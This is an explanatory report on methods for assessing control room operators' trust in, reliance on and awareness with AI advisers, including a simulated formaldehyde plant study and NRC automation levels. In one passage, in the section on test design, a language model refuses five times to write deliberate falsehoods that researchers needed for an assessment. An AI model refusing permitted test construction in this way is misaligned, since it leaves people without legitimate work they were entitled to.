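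The Checklist has other weaknesses. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) found that it met 46% of the reviewers' guidelines for developing a questionnaire. The Checklist's developers did not define trust, and they tested single words before turning them into statements. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found evidence that the Checklist skews answers towards the positive end. An average above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that operators trust a tool. Comparing two versions of the tool on the same questionnaire is safer, because the bias should affect both.

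Checklist scores do vary with how good a system is. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, each with 270 people in the United States. Participants read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. In one study the application performed well or badly, and in the other it acted with more or less integrity. Trust scores were clearly higher for the better version of every application. They also predicted whether people said they would follow its recommendations, though nobody had to act on one. McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-statement version of the Checklist, which is short enough for assessors to repeat during a simulator session to see when trust changes.

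The questionnaire with the similar name is Körber's Trust in Automation (TiA) scale, published in 2019. The database's entry, *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), lists its 19 statements, which people rate on a five-point scale of agreement. Some concern the system's reliability, and others concern whether the user understood it, whether its developers are trustworthy and whether the user knows similar systems. A person could rate one statement, "Automated systems generally work well", before seeing the tool. An average over all 19 would mix people's existing trust in automation with the trust they develop in the tool, so assessors should score the topics separately. The reviewers rated the scale's development at 62% and noted that two statements were added after the analysis.

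*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, warns that a high or low trust score cannot establish good judgement. The review instead emphasises whether trust changes with evidence about the system and whether the user's action suits the risk. An assessor can test whether trust changes by giving the Checklist after a session in which the tool is right and again after one in which it is often wrong. An operator whose scores stay the same may have missed the errors.

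### Comfort and usability

Comfort matters because an operator who dislikes a tool may leave it switched off. Assessors usually measure perceived usability with the System Usability Scale (SUS). Users rate their agreement with five positive and five negative statements from 1 to 5. The assessor subtracts 1 from each positive rating and subtracts each negative rating from 5, then adds the results and multiplies by 2.5. The score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage. Assessors cannot tell from the score why users rated a tool poorly, and a display that operators find pleasant can still lead them to misread an alarm.

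The rating may also depend as much on the person as on the display. The Affinity for Technology Interaction (ATI) scale measures how much people like to engage with technical systems. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 to 6, such as whether they enjoy trying out a new system's functions. The assessor reverses the scores for negatively worded statements, then averages all nine.

*Technology Affinity in the Nuclear Domain* examines whether nuclear operators' affinity for technology biases their usability ratings. The study builds on earlier findings that people with a high affinity for technology perform differently in usability tests. In the first phase, the researchers collected ATI scores from students and control room operators to compare the two groups. In the second, a small crew of operators worked through simulated scenarios on digital controls and completed both the ATI and the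 SUS, so that the researchers could check whether affinity was related to usability ratings and performance.

The comparison needs performance data to be informative. If operators with high affinity rate a display higher than others do and also work better with it, the higher rating may be deserved, but if they make just as many mistakes, their attitude has inflated the score. A small crew cannot settle this, but the researchers consider the possibility serious enough to suggest that regulators may need usability measures in addition to the SUS. Otherwise, a vendor could get a good score by recruiting enthusiasts for a trial, even if the rest of the shift would rate the display lower.

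Comfort is also easy to mistake for readiness. In *Ready for What?*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 982 members of the public about challenges in AI and robotics. Confidence, which they describe as how capable or comfortable a person feels with a technology, helped predict how prepared people thought their community was, and so did trust. But Wang and colleagues caution against treating either as readiness itself. The same caution applies to operators, who can feel comfortable with a tool whose errors they have never seen.

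### Age and experience in a maritime survey

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) tested whether older staff resist AI, as managers sometimes assume. The participants were seafarers and nautical students recruited through the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch.

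Participants first answered 11 statements about anxiety towards technology, such as "I am not a technology person". They then looked at chart and traffic images of two situations with a risk of collision, one clear and one ambiguous. For each situation, they described what they would do, then saw the same images with an AI assistant's recommendation and the factors behind it. After each situation they completed a shortened Checklist on a five-point scale.

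Most participants disagreed with the anxiety statements. Neither age nor sea experience had a significant effect on their answers about anxiety or trust, though the effect of age on trust in the ambiguous situation came close (p = 0.062, just above the usual limit of 0.05). Average trust was much the same in both situations. Participants mostly disagreed with the statements of distrust but were neutral about the statements of trust.

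Three of the survey's five age groups had only ten members each, so it could easily have missed a real difference between them. But its result agrees with the meta-analysis that Yamani and colleagues cite, which found no significant relationship between age and trust in AI. Together, the two findings give a plant little reason to use an operator's age as a substitute for testing that operator.

A bigger limitation for assessing readiness is that the assistant's advice was always correct. Participants' own decisions generally matched the expected ones, and few said that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. The survey therefore measured trust in a tool that participants had little need for and no reason to reject. In written comments, they raised concerns that the survey did not test, including faulty sensor data and junior officers who might stop judging traffic for themselves.

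### Workload

In its guidance for reviewing control rooms, the NRC asks designers to minimise both operator overload and underload, because an operator with too little to do may stop watching the process.

The most common workload questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number always means a heavier load. The simplest overall score is the average of the six ratings. In the original version, the operator also compares the factors in pairs, and those that mattered more get a greater weight.

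Averaging workload ratings can hide a dangerously high rating on one factor. Suppose an operator using an alarm adviser rates mental demand 80, physical demand 10, time pressure 90, performance 30, effort 70 and frustration 20. The average is 50, the same as for an operator who rates every factor 50. Only the separate ratings show that the first operator was short of time, perhaps because the advice took too long to check.

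Watkins and colleagues also note that people's ratings are open to bias and are collected only after the task, when people may remember a short crisis as less demanding than it was. They add that NASA-TLX assumes a single pool of mental capacity, although research suggests that people draw on several. For example, an operator might be able to read the adviser's output while listening to a colleague but not while reading a procedure.

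Other methods fill some of these gaps. In the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, operators rate their workload aloud from 1 to 5 during the task. The Multiple Resources Questionnaire covers up to 17 separate demands, such as short-term memory, speech and manual work. A secondary task measures spare capacity by how well operators perform it. In one NRC experiment, participants had to watch 12 gauges besides their main work and tap the label when the gauges fell below 20%, which happened ten times in each scenario. Slower taps suggest that the main work left less attention to spare. However, the extra task can disturb the main one, and Watkins and colleagues note that it is difficult to design a secondary task whose demands match real control room work.

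### Signals from the body

Physiological measures run throughout a task without asking the operator anything. Watkins and colleagues used three:

| Measure | What the sensor records | Usual sign of higher workload |
|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalogram (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain, from nine points on the scalp | More theta power at the front of the head (4–8 Hz), more beta (14–30 Hz), less alpha (9–13 Hz) |
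| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | Electrical activity of the heart | Less variation in the time between beats |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain | More oxygen |

Resting values differ from person to person, so the researchers recorded five minutes of rest and expressed each later reading as a percentage change from the resting value. An assessor can then match a rise in the signal to a particular moment, such as when the operator had to attend to both the adviser and an alarm.

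The signals show that something changed in the body but not why, because stress, movement and tiredness can affect the heart just as workload can. In the NRC simulator, the signals picked up some effects that questionnaires missed, but alpha power rose above its resting level, although theory predicts a fall. Watkins and colleagues also lost some participants' data to bad connections and processing errors. None of these signals measures trust or shows whether an operator understood the plant, so they are best used to check and time the workload ratings.

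### Situation awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on operators' own judgement. After a scenario, they rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7. Three concern the demand on their attention, such as how complex and changeable the situation was. Four concern the supply of attention, such as concentration and spare capacity. The last three concern understanding, such as the quality of the information. With the ratings in each group added up, the score is

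SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

An operator who scores 18 for understanding, 9 for demand and 16 for supply has a SART score of 18 − (9 − 16) = 25. SART is quick and does not interrupt the work, but it measures how aware operators believe they were. An operator at Three Mile Island who took the light as proof that the valve had closed could have given a high rating for understanding. A confident but wrong diagnosis from an AI tool could also raise the score this way.

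In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), an assessor signals during a scenario that a question is waiting. The operator accepts the question when ready and then answers it. For example, the question may be whether the tank level will reach its limit within five minutes. The delay before accepting indicates workload, and the accuracy and speed of the answer indicate situation awareness. The displays stay visible because an operator who knows where to find a fact quickly may not need to remember it.

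The questions interrupt the work and can draw the operator's attention to something they would have overlooked. An operator with an AI adviser could also read the answers from its screen, so some questions should cover matters on which the adviser is wrong or gives no information.

### Right and wrong answers accepted

None of these measures shows whether operators rely on a tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Measuring this requires a test in which the assessors know which of the tool's answers are right. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes a framework for comparing users' trust in a language model with its trustworthiness. The paper is concerned with both people misusing unreliable models and people failing to use reliable ones.

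Signal detection theory separates an operator's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the operator's general tendency to accept. Let H be the share of right answers that the operator accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the operator accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.95) = 1.64 and z(0.10) = −1.28. The two measures are

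d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the operator tells right answers from wrong ones. It is zero when the operator accepts both equally often, and it rises as the operator separates them better. The second, the criterion c, is negative when the operator leans towards accepting answers and positive when the operator leans towards rejecting them.

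Suppose two operators each judge 100 answers from an adviser, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| H | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| d′ | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| c | −0.82 | 0.30 |
| Answers judged correctly | 86 | 78 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 10 of 86 (12%) | 2 of 62 (3%) |

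Operator A judges 86 answers correctly, against 78 for the other operator, and would rank first on a test that counted only correct judgements. But A also accepts five times as many wrong answers. A questionnaire might have shown that A trusts the tool more, but not that A accepts half of the tool's wrong answers.

Which operator is readier depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If rejecting a right answer does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does k units, A's mistakes do 4 + 10k units of harm and B's do 20 + 2k. These totals are equal at k = 2, so B is the safer operator if accepting a wrong answer is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a right one. At k = 10, which is plausible when the wrong action could release toxic gas, A's mistakes do 104 units of harm and B's do 40.

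Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a rule for the best criterion. They work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of how well people use AI. They count a caught error as a hit, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. Translated to this example, with no cost for correct decisions, an operator should accept an answer only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear with a right answer as with a wrong one, where

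β = (share of wrong answers / share of right answers) × k = 0.25k

Under the theory's usual assumptions, an operator's actual threshold is e raised to the power c × d′, which gives 0.26 for A and 1.81 for B. Operator A therefore behaves as if both mistakes were about equally bad, and B as if a wrong acceptance were about seven times worse. A's readiness to accept would be sensible for a tool that searches old documents, where a bad result wastes a little of the user's time, but it is unsuitable for one that advises on a dangerous process.

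Much of A's weakness may be correctable. If A kept the same ability to discriminate but adopted the best criterion, the cost at k = 10 would fall from 104 units to about 48. Training on the consequences of error might change A's criterion in this way. An operator with a low d′ instead needs better evidence on the display or more knowledge of the process.

B still wrongly rejects 20 answers, and some of those rejections could be dangerous. If the adviser correctly warns that a tank will overflow and B spends the remaining minutes looking for another cause, the rejection is as dangerous as a wrong acceptance. The assessor has to work with people who know the process to decide how serious each type of error is in each scenario. The assessor should also record how long an operator takes to decide, because neither d′ nor c measures this.

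### Designing the test

With only 20 wrong answers, such a test gives imprecise estimates. The difference of 0.31 between the operators' d′ values is smaller than its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), which is about 0.55, so the test does not show that B discriminates better. The difference in c is 1.13, about four times its standard error, which shows that A accepts more readily. Perfect scores are also a problem because z is infinite for a share of 0 or 1. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds one half to the count and one to the total, so an operator who accepts none of the 20 wrong answers gets F = 0.5 / 21 = 0.024.

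The test needs both correct and incorrect AI answers, because if assessors score only the errors that operators catch, an operator who rejects everything gets full marks. Peh and colleagues therefore place true but surprising statements beside the errors. Their language model refused all five times they instructed it to state a falsehood about the test material, so they now insert errors into its draft with separate software.

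A test in which one answer in five is wrong may also make operators more careful than they would be in the plant. If the real adviser fails once in a few hundred cases, operators will see long runs of right answers and may stop checking. Some sessions should therefore contain only one error, placed late. Assessors can learn little about one operator from a single error, but they can combine these sessions across many operators to see how often operators miss it.

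Running comparable cases without the tool also helps. An operator who knows the process well may reject wrong advice because the right answer is obvious, and a high d′ would then reflect that knowledge more than skill in working with the tool. The plant benefits either way, but the difference matters when a less experienced operator takes over the desk.

### Trust after an error

After operators notice an error, they may reject correct advice for some time. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, tested ways to limit this. They showed 68 participants a language model's answers to 20 general trivia questions, and the third answer contained an error. Each participant was given one of three remedies: a confidence score, an explanation of what the system could do, or a means of giving feedback. After every answer,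 participants rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model.

Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later, with no difference between the three remedies. Ratings of reliability recovered far faster than trust, and participants' comments described a lasting distrust despite the later correct answers. Martell and colleagues conclude that developers should make a model accurate before people use it, because early errors may damage trust permanently.

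Part of the drop in trust was reasonable. The model had answered two of the first three questions correctly, or 67%. Its record then rose to 80% after five questions, 90% after ten and 95% after twenty, so it also climbed fast and then flattened. A person who followed the record would have lost and regained trust in a similar way. But trust recovered more slowly than the reliability ratings, which is better evidence that it fell too far. The experiment does not show whether the remedies helped, because every participant received one.

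In a plant, as in the trivia quiz, an early error probably lowers trust faster than right answers restore it, because new users of any tool have little other experience to weigh against a mistake. But trust probably recovers at a different speed in a plant. Quiz participants risked nothing when the model was wrong, whereas an operator who acted on a wrong diagnosis might remember it for years and warn colleagues. Operators can also check advice against instruments and learn the cause of an error, which could make their loss of trust more specific. For example, if an AI adviser fails because one flow meter has drifted, they can still trust its diagnoses of other equipment.

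The experiment measured participants' opinions and did not require them to act on the answers. To test trust repair for a plant, assessors would place an error early in a series of simulator scenarios and compare H and F before and after it. If F fell more than H, operators would have become better at rejecting wrong advice, whereas an equal fall in both would mean only that they had become more reluctant to accept any advice.

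## Does AI advice help operators in a simulated chemical plant?

Researchers at Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and partner organisations had people run a simulated formaldehyde plant, gave some of them an AI adviser, and recorded what they did when equipment failed. For two of the three faults, participants with the adviser took their first corrective action about three minutes sooner. For the hardest fault, the adviser made no clear difference, and participants who had it scored lower on situation awareness.

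### The plant and the people who ran it

The simulated plant makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour by reacting methanol with air. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a control desk with three screens. One shows the whole plant, one shows a chosen section in detail, and one lists the alarms and whatever help the participant has. Some of the 80 alarms need no response.

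Every participant faced three faults, in order of increasing difficulty. In the tank fault, the automatic control of nitrogen flow into a methanol storage tank fails. A pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure falls, and the tank can implode or let in air, which creates a flammable mixture. In the supply fault, the main nitrogen source fails, and the participant has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start. In the reactor fault, a cooling control fails and can't be repaired from the control room, so the participant has to call a supervisor, who sends a field operator. The participant must also keep the reactor from overheating until the run ends after 18 minutes, despite a flood of alarms.

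The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few doctoral students, professors and other staff, and their average age was 25. Amazu and colleagues list the lack of real control room operators as a limitation. Participants watched a five-minute video and trained for 30 to 45 minutes before the first fault. Because everyone faced the reactor fault last, it is hard to separate the effect of its difficulty from that of tiredness.

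The researchers divided the participants equally among four set-ups:

| Set-up | Alarms | Procedures | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Set-ups 3 and 4 differ only in the adviser, so comparing their groups gives the best evidence of what it adds. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared 23 people without the adviser and 25 with it. The simulator logged every action, eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked, and a smartwatch recorded how their bodies responded. Participants also answered questions based on SPAM during each fault and completed NASA-TLX and SART after it.

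The team published the main results in February 2024 and further analyses up to September. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the data the team released, which has gaps, including missing eye-tracking records for the first 20 participants. A later paper, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), uses the logs of the same 92 people to predict whether an operator will respond correctly to an alarm, so it does not test the adviser on new participants.

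### How the adviser reaches a recommendation

The core of the adviser is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. It connects measurements such as nitrogen flow and tank pressure to possible faults, the operator's available actions and the cost of an accident. Mietkiewicz and colleagues based much of it on the physical equations of the process and divided each quantity into ranges to keep the calculations manageable. Two of the researchers worked for Hugin Expert, whose software runs the diagram.

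The adviser first checks whether the plant's readings fit together. For readings ε₁ to εₙ, it calculates

conf = log [P(ε₁) × … × P(εₙ) / P(ε₁, …, εₙ)]

The numerator is the probability of seeing all the readings at once if they were unrelated, and the denominator is the probability the model gives to that combination. The readings conflict if the natural logarithm of this ratio is above zero. Suppose the model gives a 95% probability that automatic control is on and a 2% probability that nitrogen flow is low, but only a 0.1% probability of both together. The ratio is 0.95 × 0.02 / 0.001 = 19, and its natural logarithm is 2.9, so the readings conflict.

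The adviser then adds possible faults to the readings to see whether one removes the conflict. If a controller fault has a probability of 0.1% and is present in 90% of cases where the two readings occur together, adding it lowers the result to −3.9, and the adviser treats it as the likely cause.

Next, it ranks the possible actions by expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | ε)

Here U(a, h) is the value of taking action a when h is the true state of affairs, and P(h | ε) is the probability of h given the readings. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that the controller has failed, and leaving a failed controller on automatic would lead to an accident costing $1 million. The expected utility of doing nothing is −$900,000. If switching to manual control costs $5,000 whether or not the controller has failed, its expected utility is −$5,000, so the adviser recommends switching. The real diagram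 repeats such calculations for each of the next ten minutes, so it can warn of events minutes in advance.

The diagram works in ranges, so it can recommend a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour but not an exact value. A reinforcement-learning agent trained for that type of fault proposes one. During training, it was penalised whenever the process strayed from its target. The operator sees the agent's value only if it lies within the diagram's range, and otherwise sees only the range. This keeps extreme values proposed by the agent from reaching the operator, but it doesn't help if the diagram's range is wrong.

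### One fault, from the first deviation to recovery

The tank fault begins one minute into the run. Nitrogen flow drops below its usual rate of about 4 cubic metres an hour even though the control is still on automatic, and the tank pressure starts to fall.

A participant without the adviser sees alarms for low flow and low pressure and has to decide which matters more. They open the tank section of the on-screen procedures and select the pressure alarm. The first two steps of the procedure cover troubleshooting, the next two cover corrective action, and the last two cover checking the result.

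With the adviser, a recommendation can appear before the pressure alarm sounds. The conflict between the low flow and the automatic setting suggests that the control valve has failed. The suggestion box shows this fault, its possible consequences, and a recommendation to switch to manual control and set the flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour. The participant clicks a button to acknowledge the advice, opens the tank screen, switches the valve to manual and enters the number. As nitrogen flows in, the pressure recovers and any alarm clears.

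The adviser can also correct its diagnosis. In the supply fault, the first readings look the same as in the tank fault, so the adviser initially names the control valve as the cause. Ten seconds later, the flow still does not match the setting, and the adviser names the main nitrogen supply instead. Participants therefore saw some advice change, but the researchers did not deliberately include any advice that stayed wrong.

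### Faster reactions, except to the hardest fault

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured the time from the start of the fault to the first corrective action, and the time to the final adjustment or the switch to the backup. The averages below are in seconds, with 21 people in each group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the adviser had no effect.

| Fault | First action, without / with adviser | p | Final adjustment or switch, without / with adviser | p |
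|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 276 / 107 | below 0.005 | 339 / 259 | 0.07 |
| Supply | 267 / 63 | below 0.005 | 361 / 155 | below 0.005 |
| Reactor | 190 / 117 | 0.14 | Not comparable | – |

The last column leaves out the reactor fault because participants could not fix it themselves and had to keep adjusting the temperature until the run ended.

In the tank fault, the adviser group took its first action 169 seconds earlier than the other group, but its last action only 80 seconds earlier. Its first reaction times also varied more, with a standard deviation of 131 seconds against 46 in the other group, which suggests that the adviser helped some people a great deal and others very little.

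The researchers also graded each participant's performance as optimal, good or poor. The adviser group did better in the tank and supply faults, but not in the reactor fault (p = 1.00). These grades depend on how quickly a participant recovered compared with the others, so they do not show whether the plant stayed safe. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared the consequences for the plant, such as air in the tank, a shutdown or an overheated reactor, and found them nearly the same with and without the adviser. The time saved therefore did not clearly lead to fewer bad outcomes.

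Advice may have stopped helping during the reactor fault because participants had to keep copying new values into the controls while alarms competed for their attention. The recommended value kept rising and falling because keeping the temperature steady required frequent changes. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but that none of them managed to ignore the others. Abbas and colleagues suggest letting the machine make such rapid adjustments once the operator has agreed. That would remove the delay in copying numbers, but it would give the operator less reason to follow the process.

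### Little evidence of a lighter workload

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the adviser reduced workload, but their measurements only weakly support this. The overall NASA-TLX score did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59), nor did ratings for mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration was lower with the adviser (p = 0.04 and 0.02 on two different tests). Even this result is uncertain, because a common correction for chance findings across seven comparisons would require a p-value below 0.007.

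The smartwatch data are inconclusive. Heart rate was somewhat lower in the adviser group, but the difference was borderline on one test (p = 0.05) and not significant on another (p = 0.09). The data covered only 31 people, and the researchers did not adjust for each person's resting heart rate, whereas Watkins and colleagues made this kind of adjustment to their signals in the NRC simulator. Skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups.

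### What happened to situation awareness

The two measures of situation awareness gave different results. On SART, where participants rate themselves, none of the ten aspects differed significantly between the groups. For SPAM, a researcher asked three questions during each run and scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5. The adviser group's overall SPAM score was significantly lower (p < 0.005). The group did worse on monitoring and on the question after the intervention, but the difference in planning could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract that the adviser increased situation awareness, but they also report a decrease in their results and discussion.

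The SPAM comparison is seriously flawed because the groups answered different questions. People without the adviser had to say which alarm to verify first and why an alarm had sounded, while people with it had to say what the advice was about and whether they understood what to do. The group with the adviser also heard the first question as early as the second minute, while the other group heard it at about the sixth, so they had less time to understand what was happening in the plant. The researchers scoring the answers could tell from the questions which group a person was in.

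The last question gives a fairer comparison. People in both groups were asked what they expected to change in the system after their action, and why. This question appears to match the intervention score, on which the adviser group did significantly worse (p < 0.005). The loss of awareness is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain because the timing and scoring could still have favoured one group. New assessors could score the recorded answers to this question without knowing who had the adviser.

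### The trade-off between speed and understanding

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that people relied too heavily on the adviser, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but understood the situation better. The design of the two aids supports this explanation. The procedure for low tank pressure begins with troubleshooting, so participants have to inspect the plant before changing anything, whereas the adviser diagnoses the problem and presents the action. Eye-tracking showed that the adviser group looked more at the suggestions and less at the procedures. They also opened fewer detailed screens of the plant.

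The experiment showed the benefit of this shortcut but hardly any of its drawbacks, because participants could follow good advice successfully without understanding the fault. In a real plant, problems would appear when the adviser was wrong or stopped working and the operator had to take over with a poor understanding of the process. To measure these problems, researchers could switch the adviser off halfway through some runs, give wrong advice in others, and compare how well each group recovered.

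Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators follow the normal procedures when there is time and use the adviser when there isn't. In *Lessons Learnt*, Amazu and colleagues propose hiding the suggestions until operators ask for them, so that operators try their own judgement first. This would keep them practised at diagnosis, but an operator who has misread the situation may see no reason to ask, and one who asks late has less time to check the answer. The adviser also helped least during the reactor fault, when operators were under the most pressure, which casts doubt on saving it for such moments.

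A short compulsory check might be a better compromise. In the tank fault, the adviser group took its first action 169 seconds sooner than the group without the adviser. If comparing the advice with the nitrogen flow and tank pressure took 30 seconds, an operator could still act more than two minutes sooner. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also propose a "what if" display that would show the likely result of an action before the operator takes it. Neither idea has test results yet, but both would make the operator look at the process before changing it.

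### Why the trust ratings do not explain performance

Amazu and colleagues report in *Lessons Learnt* that many participants with access to the adviser preferred the on-screen procedures, and that some turned to the adviser only when they saw that time was running out. Others overlooked suggestions or skipped steps. When the advice seemed to conflict with the procedure, participants stopped using the adviser. The group's averages therefore include people who largely ignored the adviser, and may understate both the gain in speed and the loss of awareness among those who relied on it.

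After all three faults, participants rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 5. Abbas and colleagues looked for correlations stronger than 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who reported more trust had reacted faster. Those whose settings were closer to the recommended values recovered faster, acknowledged more suggestions and found the adviser more helpful. These correlations do not establish that trust led people to follow the advice, or that following it improved their performance.

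But a quick recovery may instead have raised participants' trust, since they rated it only after they knew how the runs had gone. A better grasp of the training, or some other factor, could also have affected both. One participant ignored the adviser and failed, yet reported more trust in it than another who had followed it more closely. Abbas and colleagues think this person realised afterwards that the advice would have worked. If so, the rating reflected hindsight and could not have guided the person's actions.

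The experiment's design partly explains why people who followed the advice performed well. The recommended values were close to the best available, so anyone who copied them was likely to do well, whether they trusted the advice or had no better idea. People who followed the advice more closely also scored higher on the SPAM questions. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that reliance reduces awareness, because two of the three questions for this group were about the advice itself. Paying attention to the advice would raise a person's score even if they knew little about the plant.

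Abbas and colleagues also used an unsuitable test to decide which correlations were significant. They used a two-sample t-test, which checks whether two averages differ, not whether two quantities rise and fall together. They set a strict threshold of p = 0.0019 to allow for the many comparisons, but this does not make the test suitable. With a standard test and about 25 people, a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.59 to pass that threshold.

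An experiment on the effect of trust would have to change participants' trust and then observe what they did. For example, researchers could randomly assign participants to see the adviser succeed or fail in practice runs, measure their trust, and then give everyone the same faults. Some of the advice on those faults would have to be wrong, because otherwise the most trusting participants would always appear to perform best.

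### Experienced operators and language models

The participants had learned to run the plant less than two hours before the last fault. An experienced operator may recognise a failed nitrogen control and switch it to manual from memory, so the adviser would probably save them less time on familiar faults. It could save more on rare faults, but only if its developers had included them. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found it infeasible to model the whole process, so they built a smaller model just for the reactor fault. The results therefore apply to faults the adviser was prepared for, and operators in a real plant will also meet others.

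Operators who know the process well may maintain situation awareness without reading a procedure. But months of correct advice could lead them to stop checking, an effect that three short runs cannot reveal. The evidence on how readily experienced operators would use an AI adviser is also mixed. Among six participants whom Abbas and colleagues examined closely, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, but in the wider analysis, people more familiar with control rooms used the advice more. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* reports that the maritime professionals surveyed valued AI support for situation awareness but also feared a loss of expertise.

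The gain in speed is the result least certain to apply to tools built on language models. The formaldehyde adviser chooses from a fixed set of actions, calculates their effects from physical equations and keeps its numbers within a range. A language model has none of these limits unless its developers add them. Operators would also need time to read its answers, which could cancel some of the time the advice saves.

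The loss of awareness is more likely to carry over to other tools, because it seems to come from being told what to do without having to work out the cause. Any tool that supplies ready-made answers could have this effect. A language model might reduce it by answering the operator's questions about the evidence, or worsen it by sounding so convincing that the operator does not ask any.

Developers could combine the two approaches by letting a language model explain the situation and a physical model limit the values the language model can recommend. These limits would block a recommendation for an impossible nitrogen flow, but they would not detect a false explanation of why the pressure fell if it sounded plausible. The operator would still have to check the explanation against the instruments.

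## How is coordination between crews and automation tested in nuclear simulators?

In the formaldehyde experiment, each participant worked alone and carried out every recommendation by hand. In nuclear control rooms, operators work in crews, and the automation can carry out procedure steps itself. A test in this setting has to show whether the crew knows what the automation is doing, stops it when it is wrong, and can finish the job without it. Two NRC experiments measured some of these abilities, with students as operators and researchers playing the rest of the crew.

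### Dividing the work

Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. The classic guide, a list Paul Fitts published in 1951, gives people the tasks that need judgement, improvisation or the detection of faint signals, and gives machines those that need speed, repetition or many simultaneous operations. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation*, NRC staff members Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined what has changed since 1983, when the NRC published the research behind its current guidance. They narrowed 8,729 search results to 123 sources.

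Designers first ask whether a function must be fully automatic, for example for safety, and whether full automation is achievable. The answer to both is rarely yes, so people and machines share most tasks. Of the 123 sources, 111 discussed how to keep people involved when they share work with automation. Nearly all of these recommended that people keep the authority to decide, and most recommended a moderate level of automation.

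They also preferred an allocation that can change during the work. The NRC uses the term adaptive automation for real-time changes in the degree of automation that are triggered by conditions such as high workload or poor performance. Most sources wanted the operator to control the change, partly to avoid surprises. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024) warn in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* that computerized procedures that adapt in this way could significantly affect safety by influencing operators.

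This agreement shows what specialists recommend, but it is weaker evidence of what works. About 39% of the sources offered purely qualitative frameworks, and 24% offered quantitative ones. Dickerson and colleagues also skipped any keyword that returned more than 1,000 results, including broad terms such as "function allocation". They searched the reference lists of the sources they kept to fill the gaps.

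Their example is a burst tube in a steam generator. In a pressurized water reactor, thin tubes carry hot reactor water through the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. If a tube bursts, radioactive water leaks into the steam system. The protection system should shut down the reactor, and if it fails, the operator shuts the reactor down by hand. The crew then isolates the damaged generator by stopping its main feedwater, closing its steam valve and drains, and redirecting the auxiliary feedwater to the other generators. Meanwhile, natural circulation keeps cooling water moving over the fuel without action by the crew.

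Dickerson and colleagues suggest that automation could take over the isolation steps while the operator concentrates on decisions. The two tasks are not fully separate, because the isolation steps help only if somebody has correctly identified the damaged generator.

### Consent and exception on one valve

The NRC's guidance for control room displays defines five levels of automation:

| Level | What the automation does | What the operator does |
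|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Nothing | Performs every task |
| 2. Shared operation | Performs some tasks | Performs the others |
| 3. Operation by consent | Acts when the operator directs it to | Monitors closely, approves actions and can intervene |
| 4. Operation by exception | Acts by itself except in specified situations | Approves critical decisions and can intervene |
| 5. Autonomous operation | Performs every task, and normally cannot be switched off | Monitors, and acts as a backup where possible |

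Researchers usually call the consent and exception levels management by consent and management by exception. An older ten-level scale puts them at levels 5 and 6, so a level number means little without the name of its scale.

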